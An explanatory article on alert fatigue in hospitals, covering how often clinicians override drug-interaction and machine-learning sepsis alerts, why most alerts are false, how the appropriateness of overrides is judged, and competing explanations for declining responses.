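# Alert fatigue and clinician overrides of AI warnings: what feedback and false-alarm correction do to trust and use

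## What are alert fatigue and an override, and why are most alerts false?

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention to computer warnings, including useful ones, among people who receive too many of them or too many that do not matter. In hospitals these warnings, called alerts, come from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians (physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals caring for patients) information or advice about a particular patient. An override is any response in which the clinician does not follow the alert's recommendation, whether they dismiss the alert, enter a reason for not following it, or ignore it. Clinicians override most of the alerts they see. A report from 1969 already described users growing frustrated with one system's continuous feedback.

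### A drug-interaction rule and a sepsis score

Candesartan, a blood pressure drug, and spironolactone, a diuretic, can both raise the level of potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. Prescribing software therefore often shows a warning when a patient's medication list includes both drugs. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), a study of the prescribing software at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, uses this pair as an example. The warning is pharmacologically sound, but the hospital's pharmacists rated it irrelevant for any patient whose potassium was normal.

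Some alerts warn of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, gives each patient in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Its developers trained it on the records of past patients instead of having experts write the scoring rule. The second version combines 66 features of a patient's record. An alert appears when the score passes a threshold set by each health system. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports, from Epic's own figures, that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025.

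The first alert is rule-based and the second comes from machine learning. A clinician can check the drug alert in seconds by looking at the drug list and the last potassium result, but checking a sepsis score means examining the patient.

Alerts can also be interruptive or passive. An interruptive alert opens on the screen, and the clinician must answer it before continuing. A passive alert is an icon or flag that clinicians see only if they look. The same warning can take either form. Erlangen's software has 19 checking modules, and the hospital set four to interrupt the prescriber, made three available only at the click of a button, and switched twelve off. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a count from one large academic health system of 53,106 interruptive alerts a month on its inpatient wards, which took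 about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds per alert.

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a sensor detects a fast pulse or a loose electrode. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) separates these alarms from decision-support alerts because they differ in their signals, their urgency and who can change their settings. Research on "alarm fatigue" is mostly about monitors.

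### The arithmetic of false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition for whom the alert fires. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not fire. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Vendors and researchers tend to advertise sensitivity and specificity, but clinicians experience the positive predictive value, because they see the alerts and not the thousands of times the software correctly showed no alert.

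Take 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have sepsis or will soon develop it. That makes 200 patients with the condition and 9,800 without. Suppose the alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It fires for 160 of the 200 and misses 40. It also fires for 5% of the 9,800, which is 490 false alarms. The clinicians receive 650 alerts and 160 of them are right, about one in four. In general, with prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*:

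positive predictive value = *s* × *p* / [*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)]

A 5% error rate produces many false alerts here because it applies to a group 49 times as large as the group of sick patients. If 10% of the patients had the condition, the same alert would be right 64% of the time (800 true alerts and 450 false). With only 2% of patients sick, the alert would need a specificity of 98.4% to be right half the time without missing more cases.

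These numbers are realistic. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports on a machine-learning sepsis alert at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Of 469,419 patient encounters, 9,805 (2.1%) involved sepsis. The system flagged 31,591 encounters, of which 8,033 involved sepsis, so again about one flag in four was right.

How often the same model's alerts are right depends partly on how common the condition is. Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Across the four systems, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. The model was best at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its area under the curve was 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science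 University. (This is the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it; guessing would give 0.5.) Yet alerts were right more often in Oregon, 26% of the time against 20%, because sepsis was over three times as common among the patients there.

A hospital that dislikes its false alarms can raise the threshold, and it will then miss more cases. Continuing with the 10,000 patients, and with invented but plausible figures for the other two thresholds:

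| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 80% | 190 | 1,960 | 10 | 9% |
| Middle | 80% | 95% | 160 | 490 | 40 | 25% |
| High | 50% | 99% | 100 | 98 | 100 | 51% |

As the alert threshold is lowered, the number of false alarms for each extra patient found rises steeply. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds 60 more patients and adds 392 false alarms, between six and seven for each patient. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds another 30 patients and adds 49 false alarms for each. No formula can determine the best threshold, because it depends on how much harm a missed case does and how much harm a false alarm does, including harm to clinicians' attention.

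The same score also means different things at different hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Even within a single hospital network, the balance between missed cases and false alarms at a fixed cut-off varies between groups of patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied a cut-off of 25 to 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model missed almost two-thirds of the sepsis cases among patients under 34 and raised about 60 false alarms, while among those over 69 it missed a third of the cases and raised more than 2,300 false alarms.

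Better information can reduce the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. *On the alert*, the report of a 2013 European workshop on prescribing alerts, accepts that no practical system will reach 100% on both measures, but argues that linking drug rules to patient data, such as the potassium result in the candesartan example, can raise specificity without lowering sensitivity. Machine-learning models can improve too. At the same 60% sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the first Epic model's alerts were correct. The second model is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false.

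All of these figures count each patient once, which makes the model look better. A score that updates every 15 minutes can cross the threshold repeatedly during one stay. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, but 24 when they counted individual predictions and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires. This reduces the number of alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the model did barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm suppressed a later correct one.

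### When a correct alert is still useless

The base-rate arithmetic explains the sepsis score's false alarms. It fits the drug rule less well, because the rule is usually right that the patient is taking both drugs. At Erlangen, Bauer and colleagues studied 160 newly admitted patients, for whom the software displayed 1,799 alerts. Two pharmacists independently reviewed 647 of these, comprising all the alerts that the software graded severe and all the warnings about duplicate prescriptions. They judged the content correct in 535, but only 105, or 16% of those reviewed, mattered for the patient. None of the allergy alerts did. The errors of content included 28 potassium warnings triggered by products that contain very little potassium, among them a common laxative. The hospital had already pruned the system with some care before switching it on.

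An alert can be "false" in more than one sense. A review of intensive-care alarms, *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022), separates alarms that are technically false from those that are technically correct but call for no action. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026), a study of software that helps pharmacists review prescriptions, uses three measures. At one hospital, reviewers found 99.7% of 310 alerts technically correct, 78% clinically relevant and 26.5% clinically useful. Any of the three could fairly be reported as an alert system's accuracy. From here on, a false alarm is an alert for a patient who does not have, and will not soon develop, the problem it warns of. By this definition, the candesartan warning is a false alarm if the patient's potassium stays normal, even if the pharmacology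 behind it is sound.

### Why alert fatigue is seldom measured

Hospitals and researchers often discuss alert fatigue but rarely measure it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched for the explicit criteria researchers use to decide whether fatigue is present. They expected to find these in systematic reviews and gathered 22. Only one gave such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which doesn't measure how alerts affect clinicians. The other 21 reported numbers related to alerts without saying which values would amount to fatigue. Twelve of the 22 reviews gave the number of alerts and ten gave override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. The literature on bedside monitors has a similar problem. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a scoping review, tried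 to produce a harmonized definition but had difficulty because so many publications defined the term loosely or not at all.

Software logs the override rate automatically, but a high rate does not by itself show alert fatigue. Of the 650 sepsis alerts described earlier, 160 were true. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would act on those and override the other 490, an override rate of 75%. A clinician who had stopped reading the alerts would override all 650, a rate of 100%. The two rates differ by only 25 percentage points, but the second clinician would have dismissed true alerts for 160 patients.

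Overrides have many causes besides fatigue. Xie and colleagues list duplicate messages, exceptions the clinician already knows about, bad timing and justified clinical decisions. Ancker et al. (2017) also describe overrides as frequently justified, though they can lead to serious harm when the clinician misses something important. Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue were the cause, clinicians should dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. In the outpatient data they cite, from Nanji and colleagues, override rates varied considerably by type, and drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. Ray and colleagues think this suggests that clinicians misjudged one type of alert, or that it was poorly designed, more than it suggests general exhaustion. If so, displaying the severity of an interaction more clearly might help, whereas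 reducing the number of alerts might remove some that patients need.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. They concluded that fatigue is a mental state that comes in degrees and varies with the situation. Some doctors quickly dismissed an alert because they recognized it, and did not feel fatigued. Others overrode an alert but still found it a helpful prompt. A doctor who responded slowly could be reading carefully or struggling with a confusing message. Some doctors missed passive alerts entirely, which a count of dismissals would not capture.

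Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline, after allowing for other influences on how clinicians respond. Counting appropriate responses keeps the 490 justified overrides from being treated as fatigue, and requiring a sustained fall guards against mistaking a busy winter or other temporary strain for it. They say the proposal is hypothetical and needs testing. It would also take a lot of work, since someone has to review patients' records to decide which responses were appropriate, and a hospital whose alerts have been running for ten years has no fresh baseline. Newton and colleagues would add clinicians' own reports to any such measure. That seems right, although the doctors they interviewed often did not experience their quickest, least attentive dismissals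 as fatigue.

### Two meanings of calibration, and feedback in both directions

Discussions of trust in alerts use the word "calibration" for two unrelated properties, one of a person and one of a model.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define calibration as the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A nurse who places the same moderate trust in a sepsis alert for a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old may be well calibrated on average but have poor resolution if the alert's accuracy differs between them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, so a clinician can trust an alert but not act on it for lack of time.

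*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model as one whose probability estimates align with observed outcomes. If it assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should develop the condition. Recalibration restores this agreement using data from the hospital where the model runs. The Epic score is not a probability, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk.

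A clinician's trust can be well calibrated even when the model is not, as when the clinician correctly discounts a bad model. A clinician can also distrust an excellent one. Even a well-calibrated model produces false alarms. If an alert fires for patients whose true risk of sepsis is 25%, three out of four alerts will be false even though the estimate is exactly right. A clinician with calibrated trust would treat that alert as a one-in-four chance of sepsis, which is enough to justify checking on the patient but not to assume the diagnosis.

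To match their trust to an alert's accuracy, clinicians have to find out how often it is right, and ordinary work may not teach them. An emergency physician who dismisses a sepsis alert and sends the patient to a ward may never hear what happened next. Bidirectional feedback is meant to fill such gaps. Clinicians report errors to the people who maintain the system, and the maintainers, or the system itself, report back what changed and how the patients fared. Maintainers can use the clinicians' reports to recalibrate the model, and the reports clinicians get back can help them calibrate their trust. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) lists feedback on a system's performance, along with explanations and signals of the system's confidence, among the influences on whether trust matches competence. A box for typing an override reason provides, at most, the reports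 from clinicians. Xie and colleagues argue that hospitals using AI must decide who checks its output and how staff record and escalate corrections; otherwise the checking becomes invisible work for bedside nurses.

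## How often do clinicians override alerts, and are they right to?

Clinicians override about four in five drug-interaction alerts. Estimates of how many of those overrides are mistakes range from almost none to almost all. Most of the evidence concerns prescribing software, where researchers have studied overrides since at least 2000.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a November 2025 preprint with no journal version yet, reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a published meta-analysis of 16 studies, found a pooled rate of 90%. Its I² was 100%, which means that practically all the variation between the studies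 reflects real differences rather than chance. With studies that different, neither average predicts the rate at a particular hospital.

### Why override rates vary

Rates depend heavily on the type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) gives figures by type from 23 studies. Two of these took place in the intensive care units of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, one before and one after the hospital replaced its home-built record system with a commercial one in 2015. "Appropriate" is the share of overrides that reviewers judged clinically justified.

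| Alert type | Override rate, old system | Appropriate, old system | Override rate, new system | Appropriate, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46.3% | 94% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% | 84% | 91.9% | 82% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 87.1% | 57% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% | 27% | 97.1% | 87.5% |

Hospital staff had tailored the old system's kidney alerts to be as specific as possible, and clinicians were usually wrong to override them. The commercial system added warnings about potassium and magnesium orders, many of them for single doses, and these accounted for half of the kidney overrides that reviewers examined. Clinicians overrode nearly all the new kidney alerts and were usually right. The override rate can therefore rise while decisions improve, if the added alerts are ones that clinicians should dismiss. For older patients,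 the later study counted only "contraindicated" alerts, the strongest category. Clinicians accepted almost all of them, and reviewers thought most of the 21 overrides were mistakes.

The way software presents an alert may matter too. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, looked at the same drug pairs in the Brigham's old and new systems. One of the drugs was haloperidol, a sedating antipsychotic that can lengthen the QTc interval, a measure on the heart tracing of how long the heart takes to recover between beats. A very long interval can lead to a fatal heart rhythm. Clinicians overrode 73% of the warnings about combining haloperidol with another drug that lengthens the interval in the old system, and 96% in the new one. The old system showed each alert as the prescriber entered the order,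 while the new one held them all until the prescriber signed and allowed several to be dismissed at once. The new system also displayed far more alerts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

Override rates also differ between settings, patients and physicians. In one study that Poly and colleagues list, clinicians overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts in the emergency department but 57% on general wards. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 102,887 alerts of all types in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where warnings appear as a line of text beside the order and do not interrupt the physician. Physicians overrode 64% of them. The rate was 86% for patients with cuts and 49% for those with nausea or vomiting. It was 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69%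 for the least. Residents overrode alerts more often than senior physicians did.

The override rate also depends on how researchers define an override. Yoo and colleagues used the software's log and counted an override when the physician completed the order without changing it. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied the same department but also read the patients' records. If a physician withdrew an order after an alert but placed the same order again within 48 hours, they counted that as an override. According to the log, physicians had accepted 182 of the 382 alerts in the sample. At least 155 of those turned out to be overrides, which brought the total to 355, or 93%. Park and colleagues had chosen 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode, so 93% is not the rate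 for the whole department. But the reclassification suggests that rates taken from logs can be much too low.

### How reviewers decide whether an override was appropriate

A group of pharmacists, physicians and sometimes nurses agrees on written criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines and published studies. Usually two reviewers then apply the criteria to patients' records independently and settle disagreements by discussion. In the Brigham's later study, for example, the reviewers considered whether the patient had taken the drug before, what reaction the record described, whether the drug was given for comfort at the end of life, and how long the QTc interval was before treatment.

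Poly and colleagues found good agreement between reviewers, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Reviewers on the same team therefore applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be wrong, and other teams use different ones. Park and colleagues reported much weaker agreement, with a kappa of 0.28, on whether the physician's response was appropriate.

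The share of overrides judged appropriate depends heavily on the criteria. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices in the Boston area. They first judged the overrides mainly by how dangerous the drug pair was. Combining sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure fall sharply, counted as inappropriate. By this standard, 338 overrides (68%) were appropriate. Clinicians had followed through in 214 of those 338 cases, for instance by ordering the blood test they had promised. If an appropriate override must also include the follow-up, the share falls to 43%.

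O'Sullivan and colleagues found that estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Much of this range probably comes from judging overrides by different standards, at least as far apart as the two in the Boston study. One lenient standard counts an override as inappropriate only if it leads a pharmacist to intervene. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a study of very severe interaction alerts at a large teaching hospital, reports that prescribers overrode 88% of the alerts and that pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. At the other extreme, Poly and colleagues list an intensive-care study in which none of the drug-interaction overrides were appropriate, although 83% of the allergy overrides and 85% of the dose overrides were. They record the study's criteria as "not reported".

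Sampling also widens the range of results. Slight and colleagues selected the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and took eight overrides from each, so their results probably make primary care look worse than it is. Reviews may also introduce errors when they summarize earlier work. Poly and colleagues give 63.5% as the share of appropriate overrides in an early study by Weingart and colleagues, but *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) gives 95.6% for the interaction alerts in what appears to be the same study.

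Reviewers also have different information than the clinician had. They can see what happened later, but not what the clinician and patient discussed if nobody wrote it down.

### What "will monitor" leaves out

Many systems prompt clinicians for a reason when they override an alert, and "will monitor" is among the most common answers. Slight and colleagues found it in 44% of overrides. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found it was also the leading reason at a Saudi hospital, at 33%.

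Clinicians who override an alert by saying they will monitor the patient often don't do so. Slight and colleagues checked the 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with this reason for an order for the relevant test within a set period, such as three days for methotrexate or twelve weeks for lithium. Clinicians had ordered the test in 43 cases (36%). In intensive care, the reason may be true even if clinicians do nothing further, because patients there are already closely observed. The reason "Patient has already tolerated combination" was more often justified. In 81% of those cases, enough time had passed since the patient started the newer drug for it to build up fully in the body.

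Requiring a reason does not help much. The 2007 study covered 291,890 overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centers, where prescribers had to type a reason before overriding a critical interaction alert. They gave none in 53% of cases, probably because the software accepted a press of the space bar or the Enter key. Pharmacists rated only 20% of the responses, including the blanks, as useful for checking the prescription. Clinicians who leave the field blank may still have a reason. When prescribers in the Boston practices chose "other" without explaining, reviewers found a possible justification in the patient's notes 88% of the time.

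The menu of override reasons also limits what a hospital can learn. The Boston menu offered monitoring, dose adjustment, previous tolerance, a lack of alternatives and "other". A prescriber who thought the alert was wrong had to pick "other" and type an explanation, or choose something untrue. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* cites a comparison of ten sites in which "not clinically significant" was the second most common reason. Yet clinicians may not use such an option even when they have it. In *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) examined 1,418 overrides of high-dose alerts in the Brigham's intensive care units. Reviewers thought 89% were appropriate, including all 262 for insulin infusions, but clinicians had selected "inaccurate warning" only three times.

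### Do overrides harm patients?

The most detailed evidence comes from the later of the two Brigham studies in the table. Between July 2016 and April 2017, researchers reviewed 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. The patient received the drug in 1,636 cases. Two reviewers who did not know which overrides had been judged appropriate then looked for adverse drug events (injuries from a medication) and found 56. There were 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

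This was an observational study, and there are reasons to doubt that the overrides caused the whole difference. Only four of the 56 events were definite, meaning that nothing except the drug could have caused them. Many of the rest were QTc intervals above 500 milliseconds, which are a warning sign rather than an injury. The QTc interval before treatment was also one of the criteria for judging an override, so a patient whose interval was already long was probably more likely both to have an override classed as inappropriate and to pass 500 milliseconds later, whatever the prescriber did. The adjustment did not include this starting value.

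The one life-threatening event illustrates the difficulty. The patient arrived with a QTc interval of 535 milliseconds. The prescriber overrode a warning about adding trazodone to ritonavir while the patient was receiving quetiapine. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. The reviewers considered a link to the override possible.

The confidence interval also seems too narrow for 56 events. A simple calculation from the published rates gives about 3.5 to 14, which still suggests a higher risk but leaves its size very uncertain. The same rates suggest that around three-quarters of the events followed appropriate overrides, which were far more common, so preventing every inappropriate override would not have prevented most of the events.

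Other studies of overrides have found little harm. In the dose-alert study, patients received the drug after 63% of appropriate overrides but 13% of inappropriate ones, perhaps because pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers caught the mistakes. There were 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, but the first figure is based on one event among 20 overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarizes an earlier intensive-care study that found seven adverse events among more than 47,000 overrides. When the Brigham's new system let clinicians override warnings about "contraindicated" drug pairs, a pharmacist checked 43 cases in which the patient had received both drugs and found no harm.

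Few studies measure harm. Only five of the 44 in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues assessed clinical outcomes. Controlled comparisons of patients treated with and without interaction alerts are stronger evidence about the alerts themselves. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found eight, seven of them randomized trials. The alerts changed prescribing (odds ratio 2.08), but the reduction in the harms they targeted was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The alerts might therefore prevent a good deal of harm or none.

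### Ignoring useful warnings or filtering out poor ones?

Slight and colleagues concluded that clinicians override important alerts even when a system shows relatively few false ones. The Boston practices had spent years removing unhelpful interaction warnings, and clinicians still overrode 60% of the serious ones they could override. The intensive-care results suggest instead that clinicians mostly judge well which alerts to override, since they dismissed nearly all the pointless electrolyte warnings but accepted nearly all the strongest warnings for older patients.

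In the Seoul study, Park and colleagues judged the alerts separately from the physicians' responses and found only 28 of 382 clinically relevant. Physicians overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts (340 of 354) and a smaller share of the relevant ones, though still more than half (15 of 28, or 54%). Because most alerts were irrelevant, 92% of all responses were appropriate. The 54% is only a rough figure, because it is based on 28 alerts and the reviewers often disagreed.

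Few studies allow a comparison of how often clinicians override relevant and irrelevant alerts, because most researchers review only overrides. Even if 80% or 90% of overrides are appropriate, we can't tell what share of the relevant alerts clinicians followed. Reviewers would have to rate a sample of all alerts, accepted and overridden, without knowing how the clinician responded. If clinicians were filtering well, they would override irrelevant alerts far more often than relevant ones. If they were ignoring alerts indiscriminately, the two rates would be similar.

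A prescriber who changed an order after an alert might have changed it anyway. A hospital could test this by having the software record every alert but display alerts for only a random half of patients. Comparing the two groups would show how often the alerts themselves changed prescriptions and, with enough patients, whether those changes prevented injuries.

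## Why do clinicians respond less as alerts multiply?

Researchers usually give one of three explanations. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have so many alerts to read, on top of other work, that they can no longer pick out the useful ones. The second is desensitization, in which clinicians who have seen the same alert many times stop noticing it. The third is that clinicians may have learned that the alerts are rarely right, and so ignore them.

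These explanations predict different patterns of response. If overload is the cause, responses should fall when clinicians are busier, when their patients are more complicated, or when several alerts arrive together. If desensitization is the cause, responses to a new alert should start high and fall over the following months, even if its accuracy never changes. If clinicians are reacting to poor accuracy, their responses should follow the positive predictive value, and a hospital could double the number of alerts without lowering the response rate as long as the new ones were as accurate as the old. The explanations also suggest different remedies, which are respectively to lighten the load, change how old alerts look, and make the alerts more accurate.

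### A test in New York clinics

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested overload and desensitization as explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They used the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of community health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

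Nobody has a validated way to measure overload from such records, so the researchers used proxies. They estimated the amount of work from the number of patients and visits per year, and its complexity from the number of alerts per visit and the patients' other illnesses. They could not review over a million alerts for relevance, so they treated an alert as uninformative if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient that year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats.

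Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Workload made no difference. Drug warnings showed a similar pattern for repeats, but acceptance was already close to zero and had little room to fall, and the association was not statistically significant after adjustment.

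To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six reminders that the network launched during the study. Clinicians' response to only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, peaked early and then dropped, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Response to two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that their results fit overload and not desensitization.

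If each extra reminder per visit really causes a 30% relative fall in the acceptance rate, a fourth reminder would reduce the total number accepted. A clinician who accepts 30% of reminders at one per visit would accept 21% at two, 15% at three and 10% at four. Over 100 visits, the clinician would accept 30, 42, 44 and 41 reminders. The median clinician in the study was already receiving 3.2 per visit.

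But the study compared clinicians with one another, so ignoring reminders could instead lead clinicians to receive more of them, and more repeats, because an ignored reminder may well come up again at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug warnings also accepted *more* reminders, which is odd if the number of alerts alone overloads people. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference, such as having patients who take many drugs.

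The response rate per alert can also fall when clinicians respond just as often per patient. In *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, a redesigned reminder appeared 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12, but clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after the redesign. The click rate per reminder therefore fell from about 60% to 14%.

The biggest gap is that the New York study can't separate overload from a reasonable reaction to poor alerts, since repeated alerts could reduce acceptance through either one. After overriding a drug warning once, clinicians overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. A physician who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together learns nothing from seeing the same warning again.

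A study of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin, cited by Ancker and colleagues, provides better evidence for overload. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. Clinicians were overriding warnings that mattered, which a sensible reaction to poor alerts would not fully explain. However, an influential 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

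### When ignoring an alert makes sense

A simple model shows how a careful clinician could come to ignore a whole class of alerts. Let *B* be the benefit of checking an alert that turns out to be right and *C* the cost of checking any alert. Checking pays when

positive predictive value × *B* > *C*

or, put differently, when the positive predictive value is higher than *C*/*B*.

Suppose a clinician receives 1,000 drug warnings a year, about the median in the New York study. The other numbers here are invented. Each warning takes a minute to check properly, and five of the 1,000 would prevent an injury. Preventing an injury does as much good as spending 100 minutes on other patients. Checking every warning is therefore worthwhile only if more than 1% of them would prevent an injury, and here 0.5% would. Checking them all would take 1,000 minutes and do as much good as 500 minutes spent on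 other patients. The clinician's patients as a group are better off if the clinician skips every warning, but five of them are injured. A reviewer who later read those five records would probably call the overrides inappropriate.

Now suppose the software marks 100 of the warnings as severe, including four of the five useful ones. The severe warnings are right 4% of the time, so checking them takes 100 minutes and brings 400 minutes' worth of benefit. The clinician should check those and skip the other 900, which contain one useful warning. The clinician can then prevent four of the five injuries, even though the software displays as many warnings as before.

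The same model explains overload, because the value of a clinician's minute depends on what else they could do with it. If patients are waiting and a minute with them does five times as much good as usual, checking is worthwhile only above 5%, and even the severe warnings fall below that threshold. More alerts can therefore reduce responses even if accuracy stays the same, because they use up time that has become more valuable.

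The benefit of checking an alert should include only what the clinician would otherwise have missed. The sepsis alert described earlier was right about a quarter of the time, so if examining a patient takes ten minutes, clinicians spend about 40 minutes for each case they find. Finding a case is surely worth more than that. But if clinicians had already recognized nine in ten of those cases, only about 2.5% of the alerts would lead them to a new one, and each new case would take about 400 minutes to find.

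In the model, clinicians know how often an alert is right and properly weigh a patient's injury against their own time, but neither is guaranteed. Clinicians who stop checking a type of alert also stop learning how often it is right, so they may not find out if the hospital fixes the rule behind it.

### Experiments with unreliable alarms

Most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, although the model implies that someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones should respond to all or none. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), alarms interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all or none.

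Matching is usually a poor strategy when alarms look alike. If a quarter of the alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. A person who responds to a random quarter is right 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75) and still misses three-quarters of the true alarms. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may also be matching. But a clinician who accepts a fifth of reminders could equally be choosing the right fifth, because clinicians know things about their patients that the students didn't know about their alarms.

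People are much less likely to ignore alarms when they can check whether the alarms are valid. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants, using alarms that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants could not check the alarms and the alarms were right half the time or less, most left a substantial number unanswered. This is the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people exposed to false alarms learn to disregard true ones. The effect was much smaller when participants could check, even though checking took time away from another task. Making the check more laborious did not alter this result, but adding a further task did.

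This favors putting the evidence inside prescribing alerts, for example by showing the latest potassium result next to the warning about candesartan and spironolactone. Given these experiments, Ancker and colleagues may have found no effect of workload because they counted patients and visits over a year, which is a poor measure of how busy a clinician was when a particular alert appeared.

False alarms may also affect what people do when there is no alarm. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (not taking precautions when it is silent). Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly. A nurse complies with a sepsis alert by examining the patient, and relies on the alert system by not looking for sepsis in patients without an alert. On Meyer's account, false alarms should weaken compliance, and missed cases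 should weaken reliance.

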